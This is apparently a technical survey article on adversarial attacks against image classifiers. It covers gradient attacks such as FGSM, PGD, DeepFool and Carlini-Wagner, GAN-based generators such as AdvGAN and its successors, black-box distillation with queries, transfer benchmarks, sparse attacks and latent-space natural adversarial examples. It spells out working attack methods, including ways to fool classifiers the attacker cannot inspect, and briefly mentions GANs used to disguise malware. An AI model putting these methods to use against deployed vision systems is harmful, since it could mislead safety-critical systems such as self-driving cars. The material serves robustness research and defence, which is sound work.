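# GANs for adversarial examples and for ambiguous samples near the decision boundary

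## Classifiers, decision boundaries, adversarial examples and GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce new data, usually images, resembling a given collection. Researchers also use GANs to examine a third network, a trained image classifier. Some build a generator of images that the classifier mislabels, which is work on adversarial attacks, a branch of machine learning security. Others build a generator of realistic images for which the classifier gives nearly equal scores to two or more classes. This work is closer to software testing and to interpretability, the study of how trained models reach their outputs. Both groups use mostly the same techniques, and it is often impossible to tell from the classifier's output alone which kind of image it received.

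### From scores to a decision

Take a classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 3s, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of digits. Each image x is a list of 784 pixel intensities between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class from them, and these scores, known as logits, can take any value. A function called softmax then turns the logits Z into positive outputs F that sum to 1:

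$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

With two classes, the output for "5" depends only on how much its logit exceeds the logit for "3". A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal logits give 0.5. The output is 0.5 whether both logits are 9 or both are −9, so it does not distinguish an image with strong signs of both digits from an image with signs of neither.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's two highest class scores are equal. For the 5-versus-3 classifier, these are the inputs with an output of exactly 0.5. With ten digits, the two leading classes can tie at 0.5 each, or at 0.3 each with the remainder spread over the other eight. The boundary extends through the whole 784-dimensional space of possible images, most of which are noise that nobody would call a digit.

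An output of 0.5 means a 50% chance of a 5 only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among images with an output near p, a fraction p are 5s. To check this, one can sort labelled images into bins by output and count the 5s in each bin. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep reducing its training loss by enlarging the logits, which pushes its outputs closer to 0 and 1 than its accuracy justifies.

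Calibration is a property of a population of images, so even a well-calibrated classifier can give a score of 0.5 to images that are not ambiguous. If half the images with that score are clear 5s and the other half are clear 3s, the classifier is calibrated there. Calibration on real handwriting also does not carry over to images from a generator or an attacker, because they come from a different population. It is therefore useful to distinguish low-confidence samples, which the classifier scores near the boundary however they look to people, from truly ambiguous samples, which have more than one plausible correct label regardless of any classifier's output.

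### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong because somebody built it to be misclassified, although its correct label is clear to people. Most attacks are perturbation attacks, which add a small, bounded change to an existing image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three usual measures of that change: the number of altered pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly. An unrestricted adversarial example must be realistic and clearly belong to one class, but it need not be close to an existing image.

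An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance. When the only classes are 5s and 3s, the two are equivalent because there is only one wrong label. The distinction matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that an untargeted attack there may only change the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute.

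Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has less access. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks use the model's numerical outputs, decision-based attacks use only its final label, and transfer-based attacks use nothing from the target model. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds the example on a surrogate model that he can inspect, and relies on the tendency of different networks to fail on the same inputs.

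### Four classic attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss used in training, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also presents a targeted version, which subtracts the step instead of adding it and uses the gradient of the loss for the desired label t.

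Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such a crude step to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels, an assumed average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 9.8. If the correct class for an image of a 5 led by 5 points, it would then trail by 4.8, and its output would fall from 0.99 to 0.01. When they tested a linear classifier on 3s and 7s, a step of ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99% but left the digits readable. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of such images on the full ten-digit task, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM can therefore move an image far past the decision boundary, and high confidence on such images does not indicate that the classifier is correct.

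Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts from a random point within the allowed distance of x, takes a signed gradient step of size α, and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever it has left the allowed set x + S:

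$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the paper conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. It also trained networks on the images PGD produced, choosing parameters that minimise the loss under the worst allowed perturbation. Under the strongest attacks tested, these networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

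Using several steps instead of one makes an attack much more successful against the network it was built on, but can make it less successful against other networks. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to build adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-type images. One-step FGSM succeeded against ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, and a ten-step version succeeded 99.6% of the time. When the same adversarial images were tested on VGG-16, the one-step images succeeded 54.6% of the time and the ten-step images 36.5%.

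DeepFool looks for the shortest way to the boundary. Let f(x) be the lead of "5" over "3", so that the boundary is where f is zero. If f were linear with weights w, the smallest change that reaches the boundary would be a perpendicular step:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Because real networks are nonlinear, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces f with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the approximation's decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On one MNIST network, the average perturbation was a fifth as long as the image vector, compared with the vector's full length for FGSM set to fool 90% of images. The search often converges to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so the method multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. Without the extra 2%, the resulting image still looks like the original 5 and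 scores about 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the distance past the boundary an explicit setting. It searches for the change δ that minimises its own size plus a constant c times a penalty f, which for a target class t is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The penalty is a hinge that falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, then stays flat once the target leads by the confidence margin κ. With κ = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner used in their main attacks, the penalty stops falling once the two logits tie. The size term keeps the image as close to the original as possible, so the search tends to end at the decision boundary. In the two-digit case, κ = 5 would require an output of at least 0.99 for the wrong digit. Carlini and Wagner recommend such high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack transfers to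 another model.

They chose this penalty after comparing seven candidates, the best of which needed about a third as much distortion as the worst. A binary search sets c to roughly the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. The attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its changes were sometimes so small that rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file could undo them, and a further search then had to repair the result.

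### The GAN game

All four attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A GAN's generator, once trained, produces a new image in a single pass. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, define the training as a game between a generator G and a discriminator D. The generator turns a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks act on one quantity:

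$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D outputs values near 1 for real images, and the second is high when D outputs values near 0 for generated images. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the sum and adjusting G to lower it, using gradients passed back through D to G. Early in training, when the generated images are poor and D classifies them as fake with near certainty, the second term gives G almost no gradient. In practice, practitioners therefore train G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point but gives a stronger gradient early on.

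In theory, with unlimited capacity, the game ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs 1/2 everywhere. An output of 1/2 means that an image is as likely to be generated as real. This is unrelated to the classifier's 0.5, and even a perfectly clear image of a 5 should receive 1/2 from D.

Neighbouring latent codes tend to give similar images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, they got rows of digits in which a 1 gradually became a 5. Some images in such a row are shapes between two digits, although the training objective does not specifically reward producing them.

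Real training often falls short of the theory. In mode collapse, the generator maps many different codes to the same output. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, calls complete collapse rare and partial collapse common, as when many pictures show the same dog from different angles. He explains that training can behave as if the order of min and max were swapped, in which case the generator does best by mapping every code to the one image that the discriminator currently rates most realistic. This is a serious fault in a generator meant to probe a classifier, because a thousand copies of the same 5-like 3 test only one point of the boundary.

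The usual yardstick for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). One passes a set of real and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, records the internal features of each image, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set. With r for real and g for generated,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

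Lower FID values mean more similar sets. Blurred or distorted images shift the features, and mode collapse usually shrinks their spread, so FID responds to both faults. However, it does not assess individual images, and a generator that copied its training data would score very well. Its features were learned from photographs and suit grey digits poorly. FID also penalises success in a search for ambiguous images. A set made up entirely of convincing hybrids of 5 and 3 differs from ordinary handwriting, so its FID rises even if every hybrid looks like something a person wrote.

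### One word, two meanings

The word "adversarial" has different meanings in "generative adversarial network" and "adversarial example". In a GAN, it refers to the contest between the generator and the discriminator, so an ordinary GAN trained on digits does not attack any other model. Goodfellow ties the name to game theory and remarks that the two networks could equally be called cooperative, because the generator in effect learns from the discriminator how to improve. In "adversarial example", the word refers to an attack on a separate model that is not part of such a contest. Wiyatno and colleagues note that "adversarial training" also has two meanings. It can mean the contest that trains a GAN, or a defence that adds adversarial examples to a classifier's training set.

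A GAN can be used against a classifier if its training, or a later search through its latent codes, also takes the classifier's output into account. The classifier stays frozen throughout, and the kind of sample produced depends on the target output. AdvGAN, whose generator adds a small perturbation to an existing image, aims for a wrong answer. People should still see a plain 5, but the classifier's output for "5" should fall below 0.5, preferably far below. GASTeN, a GAN trained to make realistic images near the decision boundary, aims for an undecided output of 0.5. These boundary-seeking samples may be digits that people would also hesitate over or plain 5s changed just enough to reach the boundary, and an output of 0.5 doesn't show which.

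## Training a generator to perturb existing images

An attacker can train a second network in advance to take an image and return a perturbation for it, rather than computing each perturbation from scratch. The best-known network of this kind is AdvGAN, which is trained with a GAN discriminator. An earlier version of the idea had no discriminator, so it is a useful baseline for judging what the GAN contributes.

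### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to turn an image x into an adversarial example for a frozen classifier with outputs F. For each training image, g minimises

$$\beta\,\|g(x)-x\|_2 + \|F(g(x)) - r(F(x),t)\|_2$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards a desired output r, in which the target class t has the highest value. To compute r, one takes the classifier's output for the original image, raises the entry for t to α times the largest entry, and rescales the entries to sum to 1. Training needs no labels, because r comes from the classifier's outputs.

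The MNIST experiments used α = 1.5. Suppose a 5-versus-3 classifier outputs 0.98 for "5" when shown a plain 5. The entry for "3" rises from 0.02 to 1.47 (1.5 × 0.98), and after rescaling, the desired output is 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "5", only slightly past the decision boundary. Baluja and Fischer kept the original class in second place because they expected this to keep the visible changes small. With α = 1, the desired output would be an exact tie, and the same training would push samples toward the boundary itself.

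The weight β controls how much resemblance to the original image the attacker gives up for a higher success rate. With one of Baluja and Fischer's three architectures, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate on MNIST from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the images resembled the original digits less. In another experiment, they applied ten trained networks in sequence to the same image, one for each target digit. For 741 of 1,000 images, all ten networks changed the classifier's answer to their own target. By the ninth step, however, the images had usually degraded beyond recognition. These images count as successes, although an image without a clear correct label is not an adversarial example. An attack success rate measures only the classifier's output, so researchers also need to check what people see in the images.

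On ImageNet, some of the networks added almost the same perturbation to every image. One that targeted the class "soccer ball" drew a faint piece of a soccer ball into each picture. This resembles mode collapse in a GAN, where many inputs lead to one output. The piece of ball is also some real evidence for the target class, so if the perturbation were stronger, it would be hard to call the classifier's answer simply wrong.

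These networks rarely fooled classifiers they had not been trained against. One network fooled the MNIST classifier it was trained against 82.5% of the time, but fooled another with the same architecture and different initial weights 15.7% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once raised this to 34.7%, and raised success on a second unseen classifier from 28.9% to 64.1%. Wiyatno and colleagues suggest training the classifier and the attacking network against each other, as in a GAN, instead of keeping the classifier fixed.

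### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) added a discriminator to the generator's training in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. In their method, AdvGAN, the generator G takes an existing image x instead of the latent code used in an ordinary GAN, and returns a perturbation G(x) of the same size. The discriminator D compares the sum x + G(x) with real images of the original class, and the classifier under test assigns the sum a label. G is trained with gradients from both networks. D is also updated during training, while the classifier stays frozen.

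The training combines three losses:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell\big(x+G(x),\,t\big)$$

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises, the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

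Here ℓ is a classification loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the target class t, and c is a chosen limit on the perturbation's length. Xiao and colleagues give no values for the weights α and β. In their experiments, ℓ was the Carlini and Wagner penalty with a confidence margin of zero. They used a least-squares version of the GAN term because it trains more stably.

Without the adversarial loss, the generator could return a perturbation of zero, since an unmodified image looks real and a zero perturbation is within the length limit. The hinge loss is zero for any perturbation shorter than c and grows with length beyond c. If c is 4, a perturbation of length 3 has a loss of 0 and one of length 5 has a loss of 1. For comparison, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3, the largest change the experiments allowed, gives a perturbation of length 8.4.

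Xiao and colleagues tested simpler versions of the loss on MNIST under the same pixel limit. Attacks trained with the full loss succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the GAN term lowered the success rate to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length, much as Baluja and Fischer had done, lowered it to 86.2%.

The hinge therefore accounts for the 4.9-point difference between the two versions without a discriminator. This is probably because a plain penalty rewards every reduction in length, however small the perturbation already is. With a margin of zero, the adversarial loss stops falling once the target class ties for the lead, so the penalty pulls the image back towards the decision boundary. A per-image attack can check the result and correct it if the image ends up on the wrong side, but a generator makes only one attempt, and a small error near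 the boundary leaves the original label in place. The hinge removes the pull towards the boundary as long as the perturbation stays within the limit.

The 7.2-point gain from the discriminator is harder to explain. The discriminator is meant to make images realistic, and realism alone should not help to fool an undefended classifier. The discriminator may have stabilised training, but the paper reports one figure for each version, without a spread over repeated runs, and does not compare how realistic their images look.

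Xiao and colleagues tested realism with people only once, using the full version of AdvGAN. They made adversarial versions of 100 photographs, all of which fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Crowd workers saw each pair for two seconds and chose the more realistic image. In 500 choices, they picked the adversarial version 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 of 256 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. Most attacks with such a tight limit would probably pass the same test without a discriminator.

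### What a single forward pass saves

Xiao and colleagues timed three attacks on 1,000 images each. An optimisation attack of the Carlini and Wagner type took more than three hours, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds. Optimisation is slow because it runs many forward and backward passes through the classifier for each image. FGSM needs one of each, and AdvGAN needs only one forward pass through the generator. Baluja and Fischer note that the speed advantage over FGSM depends on the generator not being much larger than the classifier.

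These timings exclude training. If training took five hours, a figure assumed here only for illustration, AdvGAN would become faster overall than the optimisation attack after about 1,700 images. PGD with ten steps should take roughly ten times as long as FGSM, or 0.6 seconds per thousand images, so AdvGAN would need about 30 million images to become faster overall than PGD. The comparison with a three-hour attack therefore exaggerates how much time most users would save.

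Adversarial training requires very large numbers of adversarial examples. Baluja and Fischer reported that training an attacking network against a large ImageNet classifier took hours, while training the classifier took weeks. They proposed mixing the generated images into the classifier's training batches and replacing any attacking network that stopped working. Because the classifier changes as it learns, new attacking networks have to be trained repeatedly.

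The attacker needs the classifier's gradients to train the generator but can then attack new images without access to the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this arrangement semi-white-box. Without access, however, the attacker cannot check whether a particular image fools the classifier.

### Copying a black-box classifier

A black-box classifier gives the attacker no gradients with which to train G. Xiao and colleagues solve this with distillation: they train a local network f to reproduce the outputs of the black-box model b, and then train AdvGAN against f. In static distillation this happens once, on ordinary images that were not in the black-box model's training set:

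$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x),\, b(x)\big)$$

H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the two networks give similar outputs.

This method is weak because f has to match the black-box model b only on ordinary images, while the generator makes unusual ones. Suppose the generator perturbs a plain 5 so that f outputs 0.9 for "3". On the same image, b may still output 0.95 for "5", because distillation didn't train f to match b on images like this.

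Dynamic distillation alternates between the two networks. In round i, the attacker first trains the generator against the current copy, which gives G_i. He then queries the black-box model on the new adversarial images and retrains the copy on those answers together with the ordinary ones:

$$f_i = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x), b(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x+G_i(x)),\, b(x+G_i(x))\big)$$

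After the update, the copy should also classify the perturbed 5 as a 5, so the generator has to find a different weakness. Repeated rounds make the copy more accurate in the parts of image space where the generator produces images.

On CIFAR-10, static distillation succeeded 10.3% of the time against a ResNet, and dynamic distillation succeeded 78.5% of the time. On MNIST, the local copy had the same architecture as one of the three black-box models. Static distillation succeeded 87.3% of the time against that model, but 66.6% and 30.7% against the other two. Dynamic distillation exceeded 90% against all three, so the extra queries helped most when the copy and the target had different architectures.

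This attack still depends partly on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack that does not. The generator's gradients come from the copy, and its images have to transfer to the black-box model. The queries make the copy a much better surrogate, but they require the target to return numerical outputs for many strange-looking images, which an operator may notice or restrict. In *GE-AdvGAN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the effect of defences against queries as one reason to prefer transfer attacks that use no queries.

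### The MNIST challenge and the defended networks

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public contest to fool an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. They published the classifier's architecture and training code but kept its parameters secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The contest's page, *mnist challenge* (2017), lists AdvGAN first among the black-box entries, with the classifier's accuracy reduced to 92.76%.

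The 92.76% is the classifier's accuracy under attack. It labelled 9,276 of the 10,000 images correctly and misclassified 724, some of which it may have got wrong even without the attack. The runner-up, PGD against three separately trained copies of the network, left the accuracy at 93.54%, which is 78 more images labelled correctly. The abstract of the AdvGAN paper says that the attack placed first "with 92.76% accuracy", which is correct but easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues misread it as a 92.76% attack success rate, when the actual rate was at most 7.24%.

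In the white-box setting, Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN reduced the accuracy of a public version of the network to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD. PGD's result depends heavily on how much computation it is allowed. On the formerly secret network, which Mądry and colleagues released after the contest, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 92.52%, and repeating the attack from 50 random starting points reduced it to 89.62%. Later attacks reduced it to 88.00%. These figures come from a different network, so they don't allow an exact comparison with AdvGAN, but they suggest that much of its lead over PGD came from a relatively weak PGD baseline.

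The paper's tests of other defences have similar problems. Xiao and colleagues generated images against undefended networks and then tested them on adversarially trained ones. AdvGAN succeeded 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It did better than FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, on MNIST, FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%.

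Two of the three defences were trained only against FGSM, a weak, single-step attack. One used FGSM images made against the network itself, and the other added FGSM images made against two other networks. Baluja and Fischer had already pointed to earlier work in which adversarial training protected a network only against the kind of attack used in training. AdvGAN's success against these two defences shows that its images differ from FGSM's, but it is weak evidence that they would get past a good defence. The third defence was trained against a stronger, iterative attack, yet on CIFAR-10 all three attacks succeeded most often against this defence, perhaps partly because such training tends to lower accuracy on unmodified images too.

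The optimisation attack was also at a disadvantage because its confidence margin was zero, so a slightly different boundary in the defended network could put its images back on the correct side. AdvGAN had the same margin, but its hinge loss did not penalise the size of a perturbation that was already within the limit, so training did not push it to make such perturbations smaller.

### Later versions

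*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) changed the generator's input to a random vector and the features that the classifier's last convolutional layer computes from the image. The generator produces the whole adversarial image instead of a perturbation. Success rates against undefended networks were slightly higher than AdvGAN's, rising from 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. However, AdvGAN++ only had to lower the output for the correct class, while AdvGAN had the harder task of making the classifier choose a particular wrong class. AdvGAN++ is also less convenient than AdvGAN, because the attacker needs the classifier's convolutional layers for every new image.

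The reported improvement is larger against defended networks, but the published comparison contains an error. Mangla and colleagues copied AdvGAN's scores from the original paper and swapped the rows for iterative and ensemble adversarial training. Their largest gain, from 13.9% to 43.2% on a wide ResNet, therefore compares results against two different defences. With the rows corrected, the gain starts from 20.8%, and AdvGAN++ still scores higher than AdvGAN in every case.

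After 2019, interest moved towards images that fool classifiers the attacker has never queried. GE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's discriminator and changes how the generator learns from the surrogate. By the chain rule, the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the generator's weights W is a product:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial (x+G(x))} \cdot \frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial W}$$

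The first factor shows which pixel changes would help the attack, and it comes from a single surrogate. If the generator follows it closely, it learns the peculiarities of that network. Zhu and colleagues replace this factor with an average. They make N noisy copies of the adversarial image, break each into coarse and fine patterns with a discrete cosine transform, multiply the strengths of these patterns by random factors near 1, and convert the result back into an image x_i. The replacement is

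$$-\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L(x_i, y)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where y is the correct label. The minus sign is there because the attack raises the classifier's loss while the generator's training lowers its own. Directions that help the attack in only one copy tend to cancel out, and those that help in most copies remain. Zhu and colleagues chose random changes in frequency because different networks are sensitive to different frequencies.

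A follow-up, *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (2024), describes this family of attacks as using GANs to approximate the target model's decision boundary. This is only loosely true, because the generator learns directions that move ordinary images across the boundary and does not have to learn where the boundary runs elsewhere. NODE-AdvGAN, another successor, replaces the usual generator with a neural ordinary differential equation, so that the perturbation develops gradually, much as it does in an iterative attack. Researchers have also used GANs to disguise other kinds of input, such as malware.

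LTP (Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations) trains its generator without a discriminator. The generator learns to make a surrogate network's internal features for the adversarial image as different as possible from those for the original. The reasoning is that separately trained networks tend to share intermediate features, such as textures and parts of objects, more than the exact position of their decision boundaries.

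### The 2026 benchmark

The success rates in these papers can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different networks, image sets and pixel limits. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of more than a hundred transfer-based attacks in a common framework. The framework allows each pixel to change by at most 16/255 and counts every misclassified image as a success. The 13 targets are four convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. Unless otherwise noted in a table, the surrogate is ResNet-50, and the average includes the results on ResNet-50 itself.

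The table gives some of the untargeted results in per cent. Most input-transformation methods add their transformations to a basic attack called MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. DiffPure is a defence that runs each image through a diffusion model before classifying it.

| Attack | Type | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | per-image gradient | 57.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
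| GE-AdvGAN | generator with discriminator | 90.1 | 18.1 | 45.3 | 52.2 |
| LTP | generator with feature loss | 99.8 | 53.5 | 26.0 | 75.1 |
| OPS | per-image, input transformations | 98.8 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

OPS was the best of the input-transformation attacks. It computes gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, which helps remove directions that work only on the surrogate. GE-AdvGAN uses a similar idea during training but did far worse in this benchmark. Both generators did well on convolutional networks and much worse on the transformer ViT. OPS scored only about eight points lower on ViT than on VGG-16. MEF, a per-image attack without input transformations, averaged 77.5%, which was also slightly higher than LTP.

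A few details make the generator scores less certain. Unlike the tables for most other attack types, the table for generator attacks does not list the surrogate. GE-AdvGAN succeeded 68.1% of the time on ResNet-50 and about 90% on VGG-16 and MobileNet, which would be unusual if ResNet-50 was its surrogate. The average also includes an adversarially trained network on which both simple and sophisticated attacks score about 40%, with OPS again an exception at 60.9%. That network probably misclassifies many of the images without any attack.

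Wang and colleagues themselves warn against directly comparing different types of attack, because these can be combined. For example, they recommend using input transformations to train generators. They also note that many recent per-image attacks gain transferability by computing many more gradients. LTP produces each image in one pass, so an attacker with millions of images and little computing time might prefer it to OPS.

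For targeted attacks the gap is smaller. The best generator, M3D, averaged 46.8%, against 56.6% for the best input-transformation method. The two networks called discriminators in M3D are surrogate classifiers, and the generator has to fool both. They do not judge whether an image is real.

The benchmark suggests that a GAN discriminator is not what makes a generator attack transfer, since LTP has no such discriminator and averaged 23 points more than GE-AdvGAN. This is not a controlled test, because the two methods differ in several other ways. The best direct evidence for the discriminator is still the 7.2-point difference in AdvGAN's own experiment, but that experiment attacked an undefended MNIST classifier whose gradients were available in training, which is a much easier problem than transfer.

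The benchmark also does not measure realism, which the discriminator is meant to improve. This omission matters less for bounded perturbations, because the pixel limit already keeps each image close to a real photograph. A discriminator is more useful in attacks that generate the whole image from a latent code, where there is no original image to stay close to.

### Generators that change few pixels

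The generator approach remains in use for sparse attacks, which may alter only a small share of the pixels. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, studied three such generators, named TSAA, EGS-TSSA and GPG. A generator of this kind produces a value for every pixel and a mask that selects which pixels to change. The training objective again has no discriminator:

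$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{spa}}$$

L_spa rewards sparsity, and λ sets its weight. Researchers could not predict what share of pixels the generator would change at a given λ, and that share shifted as the generator learned. They therefore had to train the generator, measure the share and adjust λ repeatedly.

Song and Jung adjust λ automatically after each pass through the training data. If ρ is the measured share of altered pixels and ρ* the desired share, the error is

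$$e = \frac{\rho - \rho^*}{\rho^*}$$

If the target is 10% and the measured share is 15%, the error is 0.5, and the method increases λ. If the share falls to 5%, the error is −0.5, and λ starts to decrease. A damping setting controls how much of the previous adjustment carries over to the next.

The generators were trained against ResNet-50 and tested on ten other ImageNet classifiers. On the five convolutional networks, average success rose from 33.0% to 42.1% for GPG and from 25.2% to 40.8% for TSAA, although both altered slightly fewer pixels than before. On the five transformers, it rose from 9.1% to 13.5% for GPG and from 7.5% to 12.7% for TSAA. EGS-TSSA did not improve consistently. It can change only the regions that are important to ResNet-50's output, and most of the other generators' gains came from freedom in where to place their changes.

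The 10% limit on changed pixels had applied to the average over all images, so a generator could change more pixels in difficult images and fewer in easy ones. When Song and Jung applied the limit to each image separately, more than 60% of the perturbations from the original GPG and TSAA exceeded it and counted as failures. Success over all ten classifiers fell to 8.0% for GPG and 6.4% for TSAA, below the 13.6% of the best per-image gradient attack. With the automatic adjustment, success rose to 13.7% for GPG and 15.7% for TSAA. The method still controls only the average share of changed pixels, and the experiments covered one surrogate, one data set and one target density.

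## Generating adversarial images from a GAN's latent space

A limit on pixel changes keeps an image close enough to the original that its correct label should still hold, but it also excludes most of the images that could fool a classifier. For example, shifting a handwritten 5 slightly to one side changes many pixels by large amounts, but it is still obviously a 5. From 2017, several groups dropped the limit and searched among the images that a GAN can produce.

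In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) wanted to use adversarial images to understand classifiers. They argued that a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive an image with worst-case noise, and that such noise reveals little about why the decision changed. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) were concerned with security. An attacker trying to mislead a self-driving car can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but can also make a new sign in a different font or size, as long as drivers still recognise it.

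Generating adversarial examples and generating ambiguous samples both require many varied, realistic images. A GAN's generator turns almost any latent code into an image that resembles its training data. A search through latent codes therefore produces mostly plausible digits, while an unconstrained search through pixel values soon produces noise.

### Natural adversarial examples

Zhao and colleagues start from an existing image x, so they first need a latent code that reproduces it. An ordinary GAN only maps codes to images. They therefore train a second network, the inverter I, to map images back to codes, using the finished generator G:

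$$\min_I\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\|z - I(G(z))\|$$

Neither term needs labels. The first is small when the generator can closely reconstruct an image from the code the inverter gives it. The second is small when the inverter recovers the code that produced a generated image, and minimizing it keeps the inverter's outputs in the region of latent space the generator was trained on.

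The natural adversarial example is then G(z\*), where z\* is the code closest to I(x) whose image receives a different label from x:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(G(z)) \neq C(x)$$

Here C is the class that the classifier assigns. The simpler of two search methods draws 5,000 random codes in a thin shell around I(x), generates their images and runs the classifier on them. If no label changes, it moves out to the next shell, 0.01 further away. Otherwise, it returns the code closest to I(x) among those whose labels changed.

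The faster method starts with a large search radius and shrinks it. For example, if it starts with a radius of 4 and finds a code at distance 2.6 whose image changes the label, it shrinks the radius to 2.6 and searches again inside it. If a round finds nothing, the method samples only the outer half of the remaining range, where there is more room for a code that changes the label. When the range is very narrow, it checks thin shells further inwards until it finds nothing in several in a row. This method was about four times as fast as the simple search and gave similar results. Both methods need only the classifier's labels, so they also work on models without gradients, such as random forests.

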